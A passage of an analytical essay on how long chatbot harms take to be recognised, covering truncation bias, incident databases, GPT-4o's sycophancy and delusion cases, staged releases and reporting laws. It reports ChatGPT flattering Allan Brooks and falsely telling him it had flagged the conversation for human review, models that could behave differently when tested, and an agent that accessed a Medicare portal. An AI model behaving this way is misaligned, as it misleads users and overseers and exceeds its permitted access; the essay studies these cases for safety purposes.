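Suppose that a second chatbot, only one year old, has the same ten lags as the first, so five of its harms have been recognised. Together the two chatbots have 12 recognised harms, 10 of them from the first year, or 83 per cent. The correction estimates the split between the first year and the next three from the older chatbot alone, because only that one has been out long enough to cover both periods. Five of its seven known harms were recognised in the first year, or 71 per cent.

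That figure is right for harms that surface within four years, but for all ten harms it should be 50 per cent. No calculation on these data can recover the 50 per cent because, as Seaman and colleagues explain, the data cannot show what share of delays is longer than the longest period of observation.

An analyst can fill the gap by assuming a shape for the distribution. The simplest is an exponential curve, in which a harm not yet recognised is equally likely to surface in any coming month. Fitted to the seven visible harms with the correction, this curve gives a median of about 9 months and puts 2.5 per cent of lags beyond four years, whereas the true share is 30 per cent. Seaman and colleagues warn that a good fit is not enough reason to trust a curve, since nobody can check the fit beyond the observed range. A small group of cases with much longer delays than the rest could go unnoticed.

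The correction can also give unreliable results when there are few old cases. Of the nine chatbot cases compared earlier, only Tay and Replika started long enough ago to have shown a lag of 62 months to the first report, and Replika did. The raw share of lags that long is one in nine, but the corrected share is one in two, which is unreliable because it is based on two hand-picked cases. Seaman and colleagues recommend estimating only up to the point where enough cases remain, which for chatbots would mean leaving out the longest lags.

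Drug safety researchers have measured the size of this bias. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied 64 French patients who developed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, after taking a type of anti-inflammatory drug. Correcting for truncation lengthened the estimated average time from first treatment to lymphoma by at least 58 weeks. In simulations, ignoring truncation made the estimated times too short in virtually every sample, and the bias was about as large with 500 cases as with 100. More cases alone would not remove the bias for chatbots either.

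The French researchers had the dates they needed: the start of treatment, the reaction and the analysis. Research on AIDS shows how much the start date matters. Many people never learned when they caught the virus, but the date was known for patients infected through a blood transfusion. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes how researchers could therefore measure the time from transfusion to first symptoms. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the release date of the version the person used, which outsiders often do not know.

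### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies methods of this kind to the AI Incident Database. It covers self-driving cars and deepfakes (fake images, sound or video, usually of real people), not chatbots. For 75 self-driving-car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, the mean delay from event to report was 170 days. This mean excludes delays of more than five years and impossible negative delays.

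They also fitted a log-normal curve, in which most delays are short and a few are very long. Its two parameters, 2.84 and 2.59, are the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the delay. If the delay is in days, as elsewhere in the paper, they imply:

median = e^2.84 ≈ 17 days

mean = e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2) ≈ 490 days

On the fitted curve, half of the incidents would be reported within two and a half weeks, but about one in eight would take more than a year. The fitted mean is nearly three times the observed one. More than three-quarters of the fitted mean comes from delays of over five years, where the curve has no data because the researchers excluded such delays, so the median is a safer guide.

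Neither figure is comparable with the lags from release to recognition, because both are measured from the crash and so leave out the time between release and harm. In Sewell Setzer's case, the equivalent would be the 237 days from his death to the lawsuit, not the 25 months from Character.AI's launch.

Deepfakes seem to be surfacing faster. Among the paper's 296 incidents, those after 2021 had a median delay of 1 day and a mean of 17 days, while those before 2019 often came to light several years later. Reporting may well have become quicker, but truncation would produce a similar pattern. A deepfake made in 2018 and discovered in 2022 is in the database with a four-year lag, but one made in 2024 that won't be discovered until 2028 is not there yet.

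The researchers adjusted the counts for the latest months. If past delays suggested that only a fifth of a month's incidents had been reported so far, they multiplied the count by five, the largest multiplier they allowed. This corrects for ordinary reporting delays, but not for delays longer than any in the sample.

California offers a rare check on the database, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once from the database and once from the official collision reports. The labels matched in 15.3 per cent of 85 months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

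(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation, so late reporting does not explain the mismatch. Most collisions never reached the database. The company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the risk calculated from the database rose, because journalists were writing about Cruise.

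Kappa compares labels for whole months, not individual crashes, and the database also includes incidents outside California, so perfect agreement is unlikely. Chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so this check is not possible for the chatbot cases.

### What gets into the news

A harm has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Somebody must detect the harm, blame an AI system, make a record and pass the record on, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. The chances of passing each filter multiply. In an invented example, if one kind of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and another has a 50 per cent chance, 53 per cent of the first kind and under 2 per cent of the second enter the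 database.

Sudden, dramatic and novel harms to articulate English speakers are the most likely to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in the United States whose shocking reply spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. This closely fits what happened with Bing Chat and Grok. Slow, mild and widespread harms are seldom recorded. A chatbot that left a million people slightly lonelier might never appear in the record, because no single user would have an incident to report.

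The people who contribute to the databases depend on the same news. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submitted articles they had come across. The OECD's monitor collects news automatically, but it groups articles only within a four-day window, so a follow-up published months later can appear as a new incident with a new date.

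Selection makes the typical lag look shorter, because the missing harms are the slow and subtle ones. An unknown earlier victim can also make a harm look slower to occur and quicker to be reported than it was. If the Peralta family's allegation is right, Character.AI's onset time falls by about three months and the delay from the first death to the first lawsuit grows from about 8 months to 11, while the total stays the same.

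Data on the developers' side are even scarcer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Since the editors began tagging responses from developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system into use) in 2023, only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have had one. This figure may understate how often companies respond, because a company may have acknowledged a problem without anyone tagging its statement. Even so, the database can be used to measure the acceptance delay in very few cases, all of them ones in which a company chose to respond.

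### How two entries changed a count

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot either encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many such conversations each entry described.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
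| AI Incident Database, conversations described | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor, people harmed, after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate from usage data, conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The second row rises by four to five orders of magnitude. Two of the twelve entries for 2025 account for the jump: OpenAI's October statement on users with signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment, covering several platforms, of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm. The other ten include six individual cases and three safety tests.

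The last row rises only about 1.7-fold. The researchers estimated it by applying OpenAI's weekly rate of suicidal conversations, and its figures for undesirable replies, to everyone in the United States who used a chatbot. They estimated that the number of conversations in which users sought such support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 to about 33 per cent. These figures are rough because OpenAI's rates, published in late 2025, may not hold for 2024 or for other companies' chatbots.

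A chart based on the database would show a sudden surge in 2025 because a company had looked through its conversations and published what it found. By the researchers' estimate, millions of such conversations had taken place the year before. Treating an entry's date as the date of the harm would give a lag close to zero for conversations that had gone unrecognised for a year or more. Even an accurate count would not show how many people came to harm, because a failure to discourage self-harm is a hazard rather than an injury.

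### Harms that may not be the chatbot's doing

Journalists, families and doctors can also blame a chatbot for a harm it did not cause. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms without proof. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain that proof may never be possible. To prove that a system caused a harm, someone would have to show that the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can replay events to find out. They expect some of this uncertainty to remain even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

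The courts have not yet decided the lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT, so nobody can say how many of those deaths have been wrongly attributed to it. Wrong attributions take time to expose, and the most recent cases have had the least time. A dataset is therefore likely to miss slow harms and include recent misattributions.

A mistaken case distorts the lags as well as the count. If someone wrongly blamed the hypothetical four-year-old chatbot for an illness one month after its launch, the record would have eight cases instead of seven, and the median lag would fall from 6 months to 4.5.

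If an attribution of harm to a chatbot proves unfounded, it should be excluded when calculating the lags, because there was no harm to recognise. It should stay in the dataset as a false alarm, with the dates of the accusation and the correction. Deleting it would hide how often observers are wrong, which matters because a system that recognises harms sooner will probably raise more false alarms.

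Cases that nobody can settle should stay in the data with a label, and the analyst should calculate the lags with and without them. If the two results differ greatly, the data cannot support a firm conclusion. James Gates's suit over his wife's alleged plan to kill him is one of these cases for now, because the prosecutors' decision to drop the case against her does not establish that ChatGPT played no part.

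The record should label the hazard separately from the harm. If Bowen Wan's chat records show that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine, the hazard is established, and the measured time from release to its recognition remains valid whatever a court decides about the cause of her death. Paeth and colleagues describe a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database that already marks technical causes as "known" or "potential" and lets editors revise the mark as evidence comes in. Editors could do the same for the link between a chatbot and an injury, and date each revision.

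### What a sound dataset would record

| What to record for each case | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The version the person used and its release date | Starts the clock and sets the longest lag that could have appeared |
| The date the person began using it | Separates harm that develops slowly from late adoption |
| The earliest and latest possible dates of the first harm | Many harms have no exact date |
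| The first report, who made it and who received it | Separates private warnings from public ones |
| The developer's acknowledgement, and whether it covers the hazard or the harm | Stops a promise of better safeguards from counting as an admission |
| The first change to the product and any later ones | A first remedy may be partial |
| How the case came to notice | Allows a comparison of press, court and clinical cases |
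| Whether the attribution is established, unsettled or unfounded, with dates | Keeps mistakes out of the lags |
| The date on which the collection closed | Needed to correct for truncation |

The range of dates for the first harm guards against false precision. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use or when the harm to the families ended. The dates are also unclear in many of the delusion cases.

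Even complete records would be biased if researchers started from known harms and worked backwards. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* contrasts this with a forward approach, which starts with everyone who had the first event in a given period and follows them. For chatbots, a researcher would list every release in, say, 2024, choose a fixed set of hazards and check each release for each hazard every few months. A release with no recognised harm would stay in the data as "not yet", whereas a collection of known harms would leave it out.

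This is easier for chatbots than for infections, because most releases are public. The main obstacle is unannounced updates, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter users in April 2025. Only the developer can list all such updates.

The public collections closest to such a dataset serve other purposes. The AI Incident Database has separate tables for incidents and news reports, and records the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. A researcher could use it to measure the time from an event to its coverage, but would have to add the release dates and most of the acknowledgements and remedies. MIT has used a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk, severity and year, and cautions that the patterns are only indicative. The surveillance paper measures delays for self-driving cars and deepfakes from the event, so its data would also need a release date for each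 system.

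## What the lags imply for releasing in steps

The recorded lags are incomplete and probably too short, because the slowest harms have yet to surface. They are still good enough to test the case for iterative deployment, or releasing in steps. A critic of the practice could argue as follows:

1. Releasing in steps keeps harm small only if people recognise the harms of one step before its use multiplies or the next step repeats the fault.
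2. For some chatbot harms, recognition took longer than that.
3. So for those harms, releasing in steps did not keep harm small.

### What a step is for

OpenAI could reject the first premise, because its case for releasing in steps rests mainly on learning. The company argues that the stakes are still fairly low and that lessons from today's systems will make far more powerful ones safer. By that standard, recognising a harm after two years is still useful if the dangerous systems have not yet arrived. Tests by Nicholls and colleagues give this some support, since GPT-5.2 responded much better than GPT-4o to a fictional user with delusions.

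If the purpose of a release is to learn, the lag is how long the learning takes. Until then, the developer keeps building models without the lesson, and its rivals may take even longer to learn it, as happened with Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A long lag therefore also weakens OpenAI's defence of releasing in steps.

A developer can also limit harms it has not yet recognised by releasing to fewer people. Suppose OpenAI had given a new version to 1 per cent of its 500 million weekly users for four weeks. That would be 20 million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the chatbot in one week. Four weeks is long enough for some slow harms to show in individual conversations. But the release would not reveal a small rise in suicides, because detecting one extra death per 100,000 users a year takes about 15 times as much use.

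OpenAI did nothing like this with the update it withdrew in April 2025, which went from a small A/B test to all users within two days. When a release reaches everyone at once, only quick recognition or luck can keep the harm small, so the first premise holds for such releases.

### Seven updates in one lag

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or about one every 2.3 months. At that pace, the number of updates that would fit into a lag is its length in months divided by 2.3.

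| Lag from GPT-4o's launch | Months | Updates at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| To the emails that reached OpenAI's leaders | 10 | 4 |
| To OpenAI's public acknowledgement | 13 | 5 to 6 |
| To GPT-5 as the default model | 15 | 6 to 7 |
| To OpenAI's estimates of users in distress | 17 | 7 |
| To the removal of GPT-4o | 21 | 9 |

These estimates may not match the actual number of releases, because the pace may have changed after May 2025 and GPT-5 took over in August. The flattering update of April 2025, by contrast, lasted at most five days, so OpenAI dealt with it long before the next update was due.

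The difference in use is just as large. In April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback amount to

500 million × 5/7 ≈ 360 million user-weeks

The calculation for the 21 months from GPT-4o's launch to its removal needs more assumptions. One is that the number of weekly users grew linearly between OpenAI's published counts, which include 200 million in August 2024, 300 million that December and 400 million in February 2025. The others are that all of these people used GPT-4o while it was the default, and that almost nobody used it afterwards.

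| Period | Weeks | Average weekly users | User-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 to 31 March 2025 | 46 | 280 million | 13 billion |
| 1 April to 7 August 2025 | 18 | 600 million | 11 billion |
| Total | 64 | | 24 billion |

The longer lag therefore covers about 67 times as much use as the shorter one. At an invented rate of one person harmed per 10 million user-weeks, a fault would harm 36 people in the five days and 2,400 in the 21 months. The total of 24 billion user-weeks is too high for delusions, because ChatGPT offered other models and most people never had the long conversations in which delusions grow. The ratio is more reliable than either total, since the same reservations apply to both.

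A defender of OpenAI could answer that the lag should be measured from a later date. If the harm came from the more flattering updates of early 2025, the lag to The New York Times investigation is only 78 days. The interval between updates is 2.3 months, or 70 days, which is only slightly shorter, so the second premise only just holds when the lag is measured this way.

The fault also continued after the step that exposed it was rolled back in April. According to Longreads, over three weeks in May a Canadian, Allan Brooks, came to believe that ChatGPT had helped him make a momentous mathematical discovery.

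### Whether the delay was in seeing or in acting

Several warnings came early. If the people able to act on them recognised the harm and did nothing, recognition was quick, and the argument should be about how companies respond.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) sets out who knew what about emotional use of the chatbot, and when. OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o has a section of about 300 words on emotional reliance, which mentions that some users' language suggested they were forming a connection with the model. A year later, Altman wrote that the company had been closely tracking emotional use "for the past year or so". OpenAI also said in May 2025 that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

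The table compares the timing of four possible warnings with the day GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. The second warning is hypothetical, because nobody was running the monitoring system that would have raised it.

| Warning | Date | Months after GPT-4o's launch | Months before GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's document mentions emotional reliance | August 2024 | 3 | 12 |
| Monitoring of Reddit would have raised an alert | 29 October 2024 | 6 | 9 |
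| Emails reach OpenAI's leaders | March 2025 | 10 | 5 |
| The New York Times investigation | 13 June 2025 | 13 | 2 |

The August 2024 document shows that OpenAI had noticed the risk of users becoming fond of a chatbot, which gave it a reason to look for worse effects, but not that it knew about delusions. Its leaders are first known to have heard of those in March 2025. If recognition dates from then, OpenAI took ten months to see the harm and five more to act. If the August document counts as recognition, it took three months to see the problem and a year to act.

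With hostility and flattery, by contrast, somebody had seen the problem before release, and the delay was in getting a warning to people who would act on it. Gupta had complained about Sydney before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, and some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April update before it went out. In the cases over deaths, only the companies' internal records can show whether the delay was in seeing the problem or in getting a warning to people who would act on it.

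The second premise still holds as long as "recognition" means recognition by someone who can change the next release, because a complaint that no engineer reads does not make the next version safer.

### Allan Brooks's million words

Brooks's case shows both kinds of delay. He was a small-business owner with no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced him that his formula had limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours over three weeks. That is about 14 hours a day, which OpenAI could have noticed without reading any messages. Brooks broke free of these beliefs with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

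Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had tested ChatGPT for sycophancy after the April rollback, read the whole transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He found that once Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had submitted critical flags and marked the conversation for human review inside OpenAI. ChatGPT had no way to do this, but it made the claims so insistently that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

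A user who believes such a claim may stop trying to report the problem, which would lengthen the reporting delay. Brooks, however, wrote to OpenAI's support staff repeatedly, described the psychological harm and sent excerpts. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on how to personalise ChatGPT, and the staff did not pass the case to the team responsible for safety. Like Microsoft with Gupta's complaint, OpenAI did not recognise the harm, even though it had a detailed report from the person harmed.

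Adler also tested whether software could have caught the problem earlier. In March 2025, two months before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI and MIT had published a set of classifiers, programs that label messages automatically, for studying users' emotional well-being. But OpenAI had not committed to using them on live conversations, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler ran some of them on a sample of 200 messages, and they marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks.

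That figure is less striking than it looks, because Adler already knew the conversation had gone badly when he tested it, and he published no comparable rate for ordinary ones. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots also agree with people a great deal in harmless conversations. A classifier that marked most replies in every conversation would be useless as an alarm. It might still work if OpenAI looked for long runs of marked replies to users who were talking to the chatbot for most of the day, but somebody would have to test that on many conversations.

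Adler told Nolan that the signal had been "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Futurism wrote, more cautiously, that OpenAI apparently was not using the classifiers yet or had not disclosed that it was. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### Was the harm small anyway?

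*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, challenges the conclusion that harm did not stay small. It says that AI psychosis has affected very few people "as far as anyone knows", whereas millions of conversations with chatbots are helpful. If that is right, releasing in steps kept harm small even though recognition was slow, and the first premise is false.

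The known cases fit this view, but they are poor evidence that the harm was small, because a slow and patchy system of recognition produces few known cases whether the harm is rare or common. The New York Times found nearly 50 crises, which is about one in every 480 million user-weeks on the assumptions above, and that count is a minimum. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and ChatGPT may have contributed to few or many of those cases. The true figure lies somewhere between these two numbers, and nobody knows where.

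The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the critic's. ChatGPT probably harmed some of these people, and if it did, it harmed more of them than it would have if the harm had been recognised as quickly as it was with the April update. The lags don't show whether the total harm was small compared with the benefits.

The delay also made the problem harder to fix. By August 2025 people had been using GPT-4o for fifteen months, and many had grown attached to it. Dai and colleagues found that at least 406 (30 per cent) of 1,332 Reddit posts complaining about GPT-5 in the week after its launch involved emotional support or companionship. OpenAI's economists had classed only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional talk. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. The company would probably have met less resistance if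 it had changed the model before so many users depended on it, as Luka's experience with Replika also suggests.

### Three views of the practice

OpenAI says that "real-world use helps us spot problems" that tests miss, and that its tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns in practice. It therefore favours continuing to release and fixing faults quickly. This account fits the April update well but the delusions poorly, because real use had been producing them for months before the company noticed.

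Others would keep the practice but add more safeguards. Dai and colleagues say only that the information existed "if anyone had been paying attention", not what OpenAI should have done with an early alert. Adler wants better-staffed support teams and prompts that encourage people to end long sessions and start new ones. Futurism reported that he also wants support staff trained to handle experiences like the one Brooks tried to report. In August 2025, Psychiatric Times noted that nobody was monitoring chatbot harms systematically, and argued that doctors should advise some people against using chatbots.

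Monitoring suits these cases better than limits on vulnerable users, because a limit protects only people whom the company or a doctor can identify as vulnerable beforehand, and nobody would have identified Brooks. An age limit is simpler in principle, but it depends on checking users' ages reliably. Character.AI eventually adopted one for open-ended chats. Expanding the audience slowly protects people without having to identify them, though it delays the benefits for everyone else.

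John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), takes a different view in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He writes that in most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. If that method works for AI, he argues, humanity probably survives, because people can probably fix the problems they can see. So the worlds in which AI kills everyone are generally those where the method fails, and people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

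Wentworth's argument is about where to direct research, and it does not imply that releasing chatbots in steps is a mistake. OpenAI could accept much of it, since the company also wants to avoid depending on a single attempt. Wentworth and OpenAI differ over how likely practice on weak systems is to prepare people for strong ones.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies that people have a poor record of solving problems by reasoning alone. Small errors build up along a chain of argument until the result is little better than a guess, unless evidence from the world corrects them. On this view, the work Wentworth recommends may be the least likely to succeed, and researchers would do better to create conditions in which they can test and correct their designs. A later essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds*, considers whether researchers could start from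 a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and iterate carefully towards one that reliably accepts correction, but it still describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless.

### Reading what users post

The earliest hypothetical alert about GPT-4o comes from a monitoring method that Dai and colleagues built and tested on old data. They collected 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering three years from December 2022. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to sort the posts into recurring topics without choosing the topics in advance. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7 per cent of posts in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025, and the rise became steeper when GPT-4o launched.

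To simulate live monitoring, the researchers used only the posts available at each point. They tested every day whether a chosen topic's share had risen by more than 5 per cent over its earlier level. Repeated testing normally makes a false alarm more likely, so they used a kind of test that keeps the risk of any false alarm to 10 per cent, however long it runs. For therapy, the test raised an alarm on 29 October 2024, 169 days after GPT-4o's launch and over four months before the emails.

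If OpenAI had taken five months to act on that alert, as it did after the emails, it would have replaced GPT-4o by the end of March 2025 and avoided about 11 billion of the 24 billion user-weeks. But the alert would have been much less informative than the emails. It would have shown that more people were posting about therapy, and many of those posts described ChatGPT as helpful. Posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time. The researchers also chose the therapy topic with hindsight, and the version of the system trained on the first sixteen weeks of posts never raised an alarm about it. The method can therefore show a company where to look, but staff would still have to read conversations or talk to users to find a harm.

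In October 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader search for complaints about AI of every kind. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a language model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from 5.7 million Reddit posts dated January 2025 to June 2026. The model sorted them into 12 categories, such as privacy violations and psychological distress, and 47 subcategories.

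Rowe and colleagues claim that their method cuts the time needed to detect a harm "from months to days". Their best evidence is a group of about 8,500 posts by people grieving for a discontinued companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for good. The peaks appeared within days, but the researchers already knew when those events had happened, and the users knew what they had lost. A person with a growing delusion does not know when it began or what harm it is doing. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot detect a harm until somebody posts.

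The filter was also imprecise. In a manual check, only 70 per cent of the posts it selected were about AI harm, which suggests that around 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more highly educated than the general population, so the method is likely to miss harms to the very old, people who do not speak English and anybody who does not use Reddit. It could still save months in finding subjects for closer study.

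### Asking people to report

Social media also favours problems that make good posts. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that the flattering update of April 2025 is a poor model for other harms because it affected nearly everyone and the chatbot's replies were funny or outrageous. A fault that harms a small group and wouldn't make a popular post may go unnoticed.

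They propose that people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns in the reports. This could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency. It would decide in advance which patterns require action. They base this on the American system for reporting suspected reactions to vaccines, where an unusual number of reports of one illness after one vaccine leads to an investigation. They suggest that reports of dangerous flattery from ChatGPT could lead to a rollback.

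Relatives as well as users could report harms, which matters for delusions because the person affected may see nothing wrong. Østergaard's letters came largely from relatives. The commitment to act is just as important. Brooks reported his case easily, but his complaint failed because the people who received it did not know what to do with it. An outside body would also remove the company's temptation to disclose mainly good news. As Santa Clara University noted, Adler has described this as a general problem with relying on companies' own analyses.

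Even a good reporting system will struggle to estimate how common a harm is, because people who come to no harm don't file reports, and publicity can multiply the reports from others. Morrin et al. (2026) propose adding clinical evidence by asking patients to donate their chat transcripts and linking these, with consent, to their later health outcomes. Such a study could follow patients forward from a chosen date, which would avoid the bias of starting with known harms. It would be slower and smaller than a search of Reddit, but it could record changes in a patient's beliefs or sleep that no post would mention.

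Stanford researchers who studied logs of delusional conversations suggest that their labelling tool could flag troubling exchanges as they happen, for trained crisis staff to review. Many people in their study went through repeated crises while talking to a chatbot, so offering a crisis line number may not be enough. Human review costs money and reduces users' privacy, and with more than a billion weekly users, even a very low rate of false alarms would produce an enormous number of conversations to read.

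### What a legal duty would cover

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws that require companies to report AI incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies have 10 days to report a death, 2 days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, so companies need not report a fault that nearly caused a death. Nobody has identified an injury caused by the April 2025 update, so a rule like this might not have required OpenAI to report it.

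California's law uses the term "critical safety incident" for four events:

- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's trained parameters that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A company has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. None of the four kinds of incident it lists plainly covers a teenager's suicide after months of conversation. These laws could speed up warnings about the gravest dangers but would do little for most of the harms that took longest to recognise.

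*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few reporting systems are good at both helping an industry learn from mistakes and helping the authorities punish them, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to report. OpenAI, now a defendant in dozens of cases, has the same reason for caution. The study proposes running separate systems, as American aviation does. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

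Developers would still need human reports even with automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running a service, which software should detect fairly easily. Software probably misses a larger share of psychological harms.

### How far the lesson extends to graver harms

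Releasing in steps can fail because nobody notices the fault in time, or because the first failure does damage that no later version can undo. The chatbot cases are evidence about noticing faults in time, because in each one the developer could still release a corrected version, although that did not help users who had already died.

Some graver harms would be much easier to see. If a chatbot helped someone shut down a power grid, the result would be a sudden, rare event with millions of witnesses. The lag might be only a few hours, as it was with Tay, but the damage could still be enormous. A short lag is therefore reassuring only when the harm builds up slowly enough for a quick response to prevent most of it.

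Other grave faults could be harder to see than flattery. If a model behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, the tests would mislead its developer, and repeated testing might make the model better at passing them. GPT-4o's flattery went unrecognised for months without being concealed, because users liked the replies and the developer was looking for other kinds of harm. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary use would expose a concealed fault. The comparison is loose, though, because specialists already search for deceptive behaviour in powerful models, and nobody was searching for delusions in 2024.

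Developers can still learn before a critical moment that allows no second chance, just as engineers who must land a spacecraft on the first try can test its engines beforehand. The lessons from the chatbot cases that carry over best are about organisations: companies discount doubts when test scores are good, support staff do not pass on warnings, and safety tools go unused. These failures do not depend on how powerful the model is, and a company can correct them while mistakes are still recoverable.

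On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it. The agent appears not to have been a released product. In September the Associated Press linked OpenAI's decision to pause the training of its latest models to incidents in which its agents had probed government websites, which suggests that the company was running the agent itself. The case therefore has no lag from release and cannot show whether releasing in steps works. It does weaken the excuse that harms are slow to be recognised because they are hidden among hundreds of millions of private conversations. This agent was not hidden in that way, and OpenAI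 still took at least six weeks to find out what it had done.
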